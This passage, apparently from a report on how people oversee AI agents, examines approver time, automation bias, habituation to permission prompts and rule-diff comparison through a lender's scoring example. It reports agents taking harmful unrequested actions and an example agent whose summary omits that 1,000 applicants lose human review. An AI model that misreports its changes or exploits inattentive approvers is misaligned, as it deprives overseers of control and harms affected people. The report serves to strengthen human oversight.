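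## How much time an approver has for each change

An approver's review time budget is the time they have available in a given period divided by the number of changes that arrive in that period. If the lender's manager has two hours a week for approvals and the agent submits four changes that week, the budget is half an hour per change. The second premise, that the approver has time to examine the change, holds only if checking it takes no longer than the budget.

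Half an hour is probably enough to check the proposed points table. A manager who spends a minute scoring each of the sixteen combinations under both rules will finish in sixteen minutes, and will come across the applicant with the four-year-old account while doing so. But the agent can write another rule in minutes, and the manager's time for review stays the same. At forty changes a week, the manager has three minutes for each, which is enough to score three combinations. The manager then has to check less or let the queue grow.

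### Fifteen hours of reading a day

Software teams reached this point before most lenders did. At the London startup where agents approved changes through the technical lead's account, Manji counted the approvals that came from the two engineers' accounts. On days when an account approved anything, the median was 6.5 approvals. Manji also describes one typical agent-built pull request, which changed 922 lines. If every change were that long, a reviewer would face about 6,000 lines a day:

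6.5 changes × 922 lines ÷ 400 lines an hour ≈ 15 hours

The figure of 400 lines an hour comes from Jason Cohen's 2006 book *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, which describes about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Reviewers who went slower than 400 lines an hour were better than average at finding defects, and those who went faster than 450 were usually worse. Cohen's company sold code review software, so it had an interest in the subject. In 1976, Michael Fagan described formal inspection at IBM, in which teams of about four people prepared separately and then went through the code together at roughly 150 lines an hour. At that pace, 6,000 lines would take 40 hours of meetings.

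Both rates are old, and neither Cohen nor Fagan studied people checking an AI agent's work. Reviewers today also have automated tests and search tools that Fagan's teams lacked.

The other inputs are rough too. The 922-line change was close to the median for only some of the startup's pull requests, and multiplying one median by another doesn't give the median workload. The 6.5 approvals include approvals of routine bot updates, which may be quick to check. But the count leaves out approvals that GitHub later dismissed, and the average was higher, at just over nine a day.

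The 15 hours only illustrate how long full reading would take, since nobody at the startup worked that way. The engineer who had agents read the diffs told Manji that more of the effort of reviewing now went into making decisions. Someone with two hours a day for reviews would have about 18 minutes per change, enough to read some 120 lines at Cohen's rate. Two hours would not be enough to read every change in full even if the workload estimate is three times too high.

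### Who reviews agents' pull requests

In the first half of 2025, most agent pull requests in popular GitHub projects had no recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of them and found a recorded review on 38.6%. Only agents had commented on 58.8% of the reviewed pull requests, only people on 10.1%, and both on 31.1%. Overall, about one in six pull requests had a recorded review that involved a person.

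Someone who reads a change and merges it without comment leaves no such trace. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's, counting unreviewed ones in both totals. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as to fix something or rerun a test, compared with 1.6% on people's work.

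Who the approver is also matters. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used the histories of 2,860 projects up to February 2026 to group merged pull requests by who took part in the review. It counted the developer who ran an agent as the author of the agent's pull request.

| People in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
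| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The shares are averages across projects. Most commonly, the only human reviewer of an agent's work is the person who asked for the change, as with the lender's manager.

Agents' pull requests are also merged quickly. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, used the same collection as Duma and colleagues and found that 57.7% of the merged pull requests were merged within six minutes of being opened. Those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Some of the speed may be harmless, because three of the five agents open pull requests through the account of the developer who runs them, and that developer may have read the change before the pull request was opened.

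Agents' pull requests also receive fewer comments for their size. Agarwal and colleagues found more than 20 comments per thousand changed lines on 27.8% of agents' pull requests, compared with 34.5% of people's. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that in leading open-source AI projects, code output has risen while human review comments per line have fallen. It also quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

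### Why the studies disagree

Other researchers have found more discussion of agents' work. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 conversations attached to particular blocks of code. Conversations started by a person had 11.8% more comments when an agent had written the code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also reports that agents' pull requests received more comments and merged faster, but the differences were negligible.

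These results can all be true. Zhong and colleagues measured conversations that had already begun, so their comparison excluded pull requests that nobody commented on. They also counted the agent's replies. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request and then said it couldn't create one. The reviewer spent more time, but much of it went on finding out what the agent could do. A few long arguments can also raise the average even when many pull requests get no comments. In the projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, half of the agents' pull requests had none.

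The results also depend on when the data were collected. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the share for people's pull requests. The table gives a higher figure because it covers the whole period and counts small projects as much as large ones. The median time to merge rose from around 20 minutes to between two and three hours. Duma and colleagues' data end in July 2025, before most of this shift.

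However, a change that waits longer for review doesn't necessarily get more of the reviewer's time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' work. The median time between a pull request being opened and reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in their earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. Yet the reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their latest reviews than in their first. Yu and colleagues think the pull requests probably spent more time in a queue and less time being read.

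The share of agents' pull requests in the table that involved someone independent depends on who counts as the author. If the author is the developer who ran the agent, the share is about 25%, compared with 48% for people's pull requests. If the author is the agent and the developer counts as independent, the agents' share rises to about 65%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both definitions defensible. The first seems safer for oversight, because a developer who wanted the result is badly placed to doubt it.

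Russo estimates that differences between projects account for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests take, even after allowing for the agent, the change and the visible features of the project. A lender therefore can't rely on a typical review time from GitHub. None of these researchers timed anyone reading, so their figures cover only what reviewers left on record and how long changes waited. Still, the figures make it hard to assume that a person who approved an agent's change spent much time on it.

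### Two numbers can need more checking than a long file

The length of a code change is a rough but useful guide to the effort of reviewing it. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found that larger agent changes drew more reviews and comments, with a correlation of about 0.6. But in projects their model was not trained on, size alone was only modestly better than guessing at identifying the changes that demanded the most effort. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, could explain little of the variation in comments or merge times from size and the other details available when a pull request opens. They point out that a large routine change may need little discussion, while a small one may raise design questions.

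Checking a configuration change can take much longer than reading it. Suppose the lender's rule used ten yes-or-no facts instead of four. The agent's diff would still show two changed numbers, and the manager could read it in seconds. But ten facts allow 1,024 combinations, and scoring them all at a minute each would take the manager about 17 hours. Software could do the sums, and many combinations may never occur among real applicants, but the manager couldn't learn that from the diff.

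A long diff may be much easier to check than a short one. If the agent alphabetizes a list of 900 branch addresses, the diff may cover nearly the whole file, but a program can confirm in under a second that every address is still there and unaltered. The approver then has very little left to judge.

The time allowed for a rule change should therefore depend on the questions the approver has to answer, such as who will get a different outcome and whether the lender promised any of those people something else. The agent could supply some of the answers with the change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 people with experience of code review and uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work that reviewers take on when a change lacks a rationale, proper validation or an owner. The survey recorded opinions rather than hours, but the point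 also applies to the lender. If the agent doesn't count the applicants who lose a manual review, the manager has to spend part of the half hour counting them.

People may already slow down for configuration changes. Dao and colleagues found that 28.3% of agents' pull requests merged within a minute. Of these, 7.1% touched configuration that the researchers class as critical, compared with 18.4% of the rest. The instant merges were also smaller, so caution is only one possible explanation, and the study looked at configuration for software projects rather than business rules. A lender that gave its approvers more time for longer diffs would give them almost no time for the change to the two weights.

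### 300,000 refusals in about 100 hours

The best-known case of approvers having very little time for each decision comes from health insurance and predates today's AI agents. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system at the US insurer Cigna that compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and procedures Cigna accepted for that diagnosis. When the two didn't match, a company doctor signed the refusal. Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that they signed in batches without opening the patients' files.

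According to company records that the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, though the average doesn't show what a doctor already knew about a type of claim.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for routine procedures, and that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. Patients could still be left with the bill. Cigna has also described PXDX as simple sorting technology that does not use AI.

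Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California later in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether Cigna had broken the law. Since January 2025, California law has required that a licensed physician or other qualified health professional make any decision by an insurer to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

Cigna's doctors signed individual refusals, whereas the lender's manager signs a rule. But Cigna's list of accepted tests was also configuration, and the system used it to sort claims before a doctor saw them. A doctor with 1.2 seconds for each claim could add little. As with the lender's rule, the time might have been better spent reviewing the list.

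### How often an agent should ask

An approver with a fixed number of hours can also choose when to spend them. In *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) study when an agent should pause during a long task to request confirmation. Confirming every step can take the person as much effort as doing the task, but if the agent asks only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

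The researchers first watched eight people supervise real agents. When a result looked wrong, participants usually searched from the beginning for the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while the agent redid the rest. The model includes a time for each activity and a probability that each step goes right. If every step is 90% reliable, for example, the chance that the first error occurs at step three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. The chance that ten steps all go right is about 35%.

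For any possible checkpoint, the expected time to finish the task is the sum of three parts:

1. the time to confirm the work at that checkpoint;
2. the chance that everything so far is right, multiplied by the expected time for the remaining steps;
3. for each step where the first error might be, the chance of that error multiplied by the time to find it, correct it, redo the affected steps and finish the task.

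The model works backwards from the last step and picks the checkpoints that minimize expected time. In one five-step example, the steps are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% reliable, and each activity takes one unit of time. After the person confirms the first step, the model schedules further confirmations after the second, third and fifth steps.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every type of task both with checks along the way and with a single check at the end. The model's schedule cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Nearly all the gain came from tasks where the error occurred early, which took about 29% less time. When the error occurred late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% longer.

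The model minimises only time, so it treats a wrong hotel booking and a wrongly refused loan alike unless someone adds the harm each error causes. It also assumes that people recognise an error when they look at it, but participants in the first study missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

The result suggests that the lender's agent should ask one question before adjusting any weights, which is whether an applicant may lose a manual review. The manager could answer in a minute. A check between the two weight changes would be less useful. In the model, a step stays right once someone has confirmed it, but here the second change can alter outcomes the manager has already checked. For example, an existing customer with an old account, verified income and a recent missed payment currently scores 70 and gets a loan. After the agent lowers the points for account age, this applicant scores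 60 and goes to review. After it raises the points for income, the score is 70 again. A manager who had checked the outcomes halfway through would still have to check all sixteen combinations at the end.

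## Automation bias and habitual approval

Suppose the lender's manager has half an hour to review the new points table, which is enough time, but spends it reading the agent's summary. Everything the manager then believes about the change comes from the agent. The third premise requires the approver to judge the change independently, but people who work with machines often fail to do so.

### Automation bias and its relatives

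Automation bias can lead people to rely on a machine instead of checking for themselves. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between errors of commission, in which people adopt wrong output, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Complacency, habituation and anchoring are related to automation bias but work differently.

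| Term | What happens | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Commission error | The approver follows wrong output | The manager calculates a score of 30 for an applicant, sees that the agent has 40, and wrongly accepts the agent's figure |
| Omission error | The approver misses a problem that the machine didn't flag | The agent usually warns about extra refusals. This time it doesn't, and the manager never looks for any |
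| Complacency | The approver checks less because the machine has been reliable | After twenty good changes, the manager stops scoring sample applicants |
| Habituation | The approver pays less attention to a request that keeps coming back | The manager clicks Confirm as soon as the box appears |
| Anchoring | A figure pulls the approver's own estimate towards it | The manager would have given verified income 20 points, but sees the agent's 30 and settles on 25 |

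Complacency does damage only when the machine makes a mistake, whereas errors of commission and omission are themselves mistakes. Habituation doesn't require trust in the machine. For example, people click through cookie notices from companies they have never heard of. Anchoring can affect even an approver who checks carefully and disagrees with the agent.

These effects overlap in practice, and Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring as one facet of automation bias. Someone watching the manager click Confirm couldn't tell which effect was responsible. The differences still matter when choosing a remedy, since sending fewer requests might reduce habituation but wouldn't reduce anchoring.

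The lender's manager is most at risk of an error of omission, which here means approving the change without noticing that the lender will now refuse some applicants. Neither the diff nor the summary includes this, so the manager can't catch it by looking for false statements.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people handle these requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment as part of a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

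Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

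The fall during the session looks like habituation, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages describe different people, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it decided when the command would appear. Habituation during the session also can't fully explain the approvals, because about 83% of testers who saw the command early on approved it. Those testers may have brought the habit from earlier work, failed to recognise the danger, or seen little reason to worry about it.

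They did have less reason to worry than most users because the environment contained none of their own files or projects. A programmer who would never let an agent wipe a work laptop might let it wipe a test machine. The refusal rate could therefore be higher among people protecting their own work.

Anthropic's data suggest that people also miss harmful actions in real use. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic checker. But the checker was still optional then, so the two groups of users may have differed in other ways. The figures also rely on an AI model's grading of harm.

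Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment while announcing that the checker would become the default for many customers. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the checker refused, which matters because a checker that refused everything would have caught every dangerous command. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a programmer's commentary on the announcement, Willison (2026) agrees that people can't safely click OK every few steps. Willison also notes that the checker would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

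Even if the 13.6% figure is accurate, it doesn't apply directly to the lender. The manager sees a few finished changes a week rather than dozens of requests in a session, which should weaken habituation. But the manager has to work out that an applicant who used to score 40 will now score 30, while the testers only had to recognise a danger that was plain from the text on the screen.

Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that run a company's live services.

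### Why people reject plans more often than permission requests

Outside the experiment, Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents but only 3% of its permission requests. This difference has several possible explanations, one of which is that people read plans but approve permission requests without reading them.

Most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them. A plan contains many choices, and someone who likes four of its five steps may reject it to get the fifth changed. A permission request also interrupts work already under way, while a plan tends to come before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about the goal and has little to lose by asking for changes.

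According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are instructions typed to the computer's operating system. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. How closely the practitioners oversaw the agent also varied with the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and how rushed they were.

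The 39% figure suggests that people are willing to disagree with an agent when it offers them a choice they understand while changing course is still easy. It doesn't show that they are good at finding hidden faults in plans, because they may mostly be rejecting things they dislike. The lender's finished change contains choices, as a plan does, but the approver sees them only after the work is done and has a single button to respond with.

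People who aren't programmers can do much better than 13.6%, at least in a short session. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action from a description in plain words blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

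Participants spent only about eight seconds on each action, so lengthy study of the requests doesn't explain their success. The plain descriptions may have helped, as may the questions they had just answered about when an assistant should ask permission. Unwanted actions were also common, at seven in 18, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Whether some of the seven were unwanted is debatable. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, a call that a traveller might well welcome.

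### Effort, time pressure and training

Researchers have also studied people who check an AI system's answers rather than an agent's actions. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these experiments, had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a value that the AI had supposedly found in it. The researchers had written the values themselves to control the mistakes. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

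Participants caught 82% of the errors with a wrong digit and about 77% of those in which the value came from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the errors they could recognise only by applying the rules for valid figures, even though those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. This suggests that the lender's manager would be much more likely to spot a threshold of 7 instead of 70 than a correctly typed weight with a bad effect.

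The researchers also tested whether effort discourages people from disagreeing. Half the participants only had to mark a value as wrong, while the other half also had to supply the right one. The second group accepted more wrong values but rejected fewer right ones, which left it slightly more accurate overall, at 68% against 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds and the time they took.

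A lender that cares mostly about preventing harmful changes should therefore let the manager refuse a change without having to propose better weights. This would probably lead to more mistaken refusals, but the agent can respond to those, while a harmful change that the manager accepts may go unnoticed.

Participants who saw three wrong values at the start were not clearly more careful afterwards than those who saw three correct ones. A bonus of only £0.75 for the most accurate 10% also had no clear effect on accuracy. People with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct values.

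Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, and two weeks later judged the same images with estimates from a real AI system, which was accurate on only about half of them. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half of the set.

The AI made the experts more accurate on average, but it also sometimes misled them. In practice, the percentage mattered because a certain DNA test required at least 25%. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had correctly judged whether the percentage met that threshold without the AI switched to the AI's wrong answer. In another 29, the AI led an expert to correct a wrong answer.

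The AI was right in many of the 560 judgements and couldn't have misled anyone in those, so the risk of being misled when it was wrong was higher than 7%. But some experts might have changed their minds after two weeks anyway, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often that happens.

Time pressure didn't increase the number of these reversals, which was 19 with the countdown and 19 without. It did make them worse. The average error in these cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points. The experts also relied more on the AI when they were rushed. Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring by modelling each final estimate as a weighted average:

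final estimate ≈ (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI's estimate

If *w* is 0, the expert ignored the AI, and if it is 1, the expert adopted its answer. The fitted *w* was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would typically end up near 30%, which crosses the 25% line. Scoring rules have thresholds too, so a manager who chooses a scoring weight halfway between their own and the agent's could still change who gets a loan.

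Training may help people resist wrong advice without making them better at accepting right advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

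On the easier images with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did (44.4% of trials against 45.1%), although Kahn and colleagues had also expected cadets to do this less often.

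The cadets' training could plausibly explain the first difference, but the study can't establish that it does. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used AI. The cadets had also chosen a military career, so they may have differed from the public before any training.

None of these experiments asked anyone to approve a business rule. The three in this group also measured how people respond to an answer they are shown, so they can't show how often people miss something the AI leaves out. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't assess this. The lender's manager could reject every wrong figure from the agent and still not notice the refusals it never mentioned.

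### Rare faults are easier to miss

As an agent improves, its approver has fewer mistakes to find. Airport screeners and radiologists have a similar problem. In North America, there are likely to be three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

People miss a target more often when it is rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

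The extra misses might occur because searchers become worse at telling targets from everything else, or because they become readier to decide that there is nothing to find. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that searchers became much readier to decide that no target was present, but found no reliable change in their ability to tell targets apart. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true effect may be somewhat weaker. Drifting attention may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering thoughts.

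In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the low-prevalence effect was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, perhaps because most of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Professional expertise and time limits had no reliable influence. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people show the opposite effect and start to count more and more things as examples of the rare category. An approver who seldom learns how past changes turned out might therefore be less prone to the low-prevalence effect than people in a laboratory, or might start objecting to trivial problems.

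In these studies, people searched pictures, usually for a target they knew in advance. None of them had to read a configuration rule, which can be wrong in many ways. Still, an approver whose last hundred changes were fine has the same reason as a baggage screener to expect nothing wrong with the next one.

Suppose 500 of every 1,000 changes made by an early version of the lender's agent are harmful, and the approver misses 10% of them, so 50 get through. A later version makes only 10 harmful changes in 1,000. If the approver's miss rate rises four-fold, as in the baggage task, four of the ten get through. The lender is much safer with the better agent, but the approver stops only six in ten harmful changes instead of nine in ten. If the lender had tested its approver only on the early version, it would expect one of the later version's harmful changes to get through instead of four.

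The approver's reasons for reading also change. The table compares three invented approvers, each faced with the 990 harmless changes and 10 harmful ones.

| Approver | Harmful changes stopped | Harmless changes refused | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs without reading | 0 | 0 | 990 |
| Misses 40% of harmful changes and refuses 2% of harmless ones | 6 | about 20 | about 976 |
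| Misses 10% of harmful changes and refuses 10% of harmless ones | 9 | 99 | 900 |

The approver who never reads has the best record, with 99% of decisions right, while the most vigilant has the worst and would annoy everyone waiting for a change. A lender that judges approvers by how often they are right, or by how few good changes they hold up, rewards them for not reading. It should instead weigh the harm of delaying a change against the harm of wrongly refusing applicants for months. An approver who refused harmful changes at the rate Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands would stop only one or two of the ten harmful changes.

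### Ways to keep approvers attentive

Before opening the agent's proposal, the manager could write down what should happen to five difficult applicants and then compare this with the new rule. This would reveal the unwanted refusal if the applicant with the four-year-old account were one of the five. In both the pathology and the aircraft experiments, people made their own judgement first, and most didn't follow wrong advice. But neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell from them how much the order helped. Judging first didn't prevent anchoring, since the pathology experts still moved towards the AI's estimates.

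Yan's results suggest that sending fewer requests may not cure habituation. One group of participants set standing rules in advance, telling the assistant to allow, ask about or never take certain kinds of action. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the assistant asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who had to decide on every action. Those who set rules may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan added extra participants to the rules group without random assignment, so the comparison is less reliable than a fully randomised one. Participants in every group reported feeling highly in control.

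The evidence for planting faults is better. Many countries do this in airport screening, where software projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners when they have found one. Mitchell and colleagues proposed planting errors to test overseers, and doing so may also help overseers notice real errors. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search images for a letter that rarely appeared among similar ones, and mixed in extra images that always contained a target. After each extra image, the screen showed where the target was. In one experiment, detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms.

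The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In another experiment, participants looked for both a T and an O. When every planted target was a T, they became better at finding real Ts but no better at finding real Os. Eye tracking showed that planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes but didn't make them inspect more of the image, which may explain the result. If the lender planted only mistyped thresholds, its manager might get better at finding typing mistakes but no better at noticing lost manual reviews.

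Planting faults also takes time. To make about one change in ten faulty, the lender would have to add 100 planted changes to the 1,000 in the example, and reviewing them at half an hour each would take 50 hours. Someone would also have to make sure that a planted change could not take effect if the manager approved it.

A second approver is an alternative, but two people who read the same summary may make the same mistake. Becker and colleagues describe conflicting results on whether a second searcher reduces the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people read each scan. Forcing people to wait before they answer hasn't eliminated the low-prevalence effect.

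A different question may work better than a delay. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which the low-prevalence effect disappeared when people picked the item most like the target instead of saying whether a target was present. The effect came back in a later study that added a yes-or-no question after the choice. An airport can't search a bag for every image, but a lender with four changes a week could require its manager to name the applicants each change treats worst. The manager would still have to make a yes-or-no decision afterwards, and might again be too ready to approve.

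There is little evidence here that accountability makes approvers more careful. Becker and colleagues mention one experiment in which recording people on video improved their detection overall but left the low-prevalence effect in place. Being on camera is also a weaker form of accountability than having to explain a bad loan rule to a regulator.

Rewards may help if they are tied to finding the rare fault. The small bonus for general accuracy had no effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones faster and more accurately than equal rewards did. The lender could therefore credit its manager for each harmful change found, including planted ones, instead of for the share of correct decisions.

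## Comparing the text of a rule with its behaviour

An approver can read every line of a change carefully and still miss its effect, because a diff often doesn't show what the new rule will do. This conflicts with the fourth premise, that what approvers see reveals the rule's effect.

A diff compares two texts, and software can produce it without knowing what either text is for. A behavioural comparison applies two versions of a rule to the same cases and shows the cases they treat differently. If old(x) is the outcome of case x under the current rule and new(x) is its outcome under the proposed rule, the swap set is:

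every x for which old(x) ≠ new(x)

If the swap set is empty, the two rules behave identically, even if their text differs. Suppose the agent doubled all four of the lender's weights and both its cut-offs. The diff would show six altered numbers, but no applicant would get a different outcome. If the agent instead lowered the points for existing customers from 10 to 9, the diff would show only one altered number. But an existing customer with no missed payments, a new account and unverified income would drop from 40 points to 39 and be refused instead of sent for review.

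Sometimes a change does the opposite of what its text suggests. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) studies rules that scan computer logs for signs of an attack. One revision made a rule catch more, even though it added an exclusion that seemed to narrow the rule. The revision also added a third type of event to the two the rule already covered, and the exclusion applied only to the new part, where it skipped records with an empty field.

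### All sixteen combinations at the lender

The lender's rule is small enough to compare in full. In this table, an "old account" is one older than 24 months, and each row describes applicants for whom only the listed facts are true.

| Facts | Current score | Proposed score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Declined |
| Existing customer | 10 | 10 | Declined |
| Verified income | 20 | 30 | Declined |
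| No missed payment | 30 | 30 | Declined |
| Verified income, existing customer | 30 | 40 | Declined → review |
| No missed payment, existing customer | 40 | 40 | Review |
| No missed payment, verified income | 50 | 60 | Review |
| No missed payment, verified income, existing customer | 60 | 70 | Review → approved |
| Old account | 40 | 30 | Review → declined |
| Old account, existing customer | 50 | 40 | Review |
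| Old account, verified income | 60 | 60 | Review |
| Old account, verified income, existing customer | 70 | 70 | Approved |
| Old account, no missed payment | 70 | 60 | Approved → review |
| Old account, no missed payment, existing customer | 80 | 70 | Approved |
| Old account, no missed payment, verified income | 90 | 90 | Approved |
| All four | 100 | 100 | Approved |

In eight of the 16 combinations, the applicant has both an old account and verified income, or has neither, and the score stays the same. In the other eight, the score changes by ten, and in four of those it crosses a cut-off.

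How much this matters depends on how many applicants have each combination. The counts below are invented and cover 10,000 applications, or twenty working days.

| Facts | Change | Applicants | Effect on the review queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified income, existing customer | Declined → review | 300 | +300 |
| No missed payment, verified income, existing customer | Review → approved | 900 | −900 |
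| Old account | Review → declined | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Old account, no missed payment | Approved → review | 400 | +400 |

The queue falls by 1,200, from 4,800 to 3,600, so the 25% in the agent's summary is correct. But 1,000 of those 1,200 are applicants who lose their human review and are refused. If they kept their review, the queue would shrink by only 200, or about 4%. With the change, the lender would refuse 50 people every working day whose files a staff member now reads.

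The manager couldn't have found this by comparing totals, because both rules approve five combinations, review six and decline five. With the list of four groups, the manager could probably decide about the refusals within a minute. The list also shows that the software would now approve 900 people with newer accounts, whose files someone has read until now. This may break the instruction not to approve riskier applicants. The manager can't tell from the table whether these people are riskier, because it doesn't show how they would repay.

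Whoever prepares a comparison has to decide what counts as an outcome. If the score counts, eight combinations differ rather than four, which matters when other systems read the score. *Which Archived Results Survive a Rule Change?* (2026) compared an earlier and a newer version of a parser, a program that extracts data from files, on 312 archived records. A calculated amount differed in six records and the recorded source differed in 11, so comparing only the amounts would have missed almost half of the changed records.

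### Rules with too many combinations to list

Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations. Twenty facts allow about a million, which a computer can list easily. Forty allow about 1.1 trillion, and listing them at a million per second would take nearly 13 days. At the same rate, listing the combinations of sixty facts would take more than 36,000 years.

The list can stay finite even when it includes numerical facts. Suppose the new rule counted an account as old after 18 months instead of 24. Three ranges would cover every possible age: up to 18 months, over 18 and up to 24, and over 24. *ODRL Policy Comparison Through Normalisation* (2026) applies a similar idea to policies about how people may use data. Its method breaks each rule into simple rules over such ranges, then checks which simple rules two policies share. This shows whether the policies are equivalent or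 one covers everything in the other.

*Expressiveness and Convertibility of Rule-Based Access Control Policies* (2026) formalises the lender's table for policies that permit or deny requests. In each row of such a table, called a minterm, every condition is either true or false. The meaning of a policy is the set of minterms in which it permits a request. For one kind of policy, this set contains every minterm that matches a permitting rule and no denying rule. Two policies with the same set mean the same thing, even if their texts have little in common.

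When there are too many rows to write out, a logical solver can search for a difference without trying each one. To find applicants who would lose a review and get a refusal, the lender could ask the solver for a combination that satisfies both of these conditions:

40A + 30M + 20V + 10E ≥ 40

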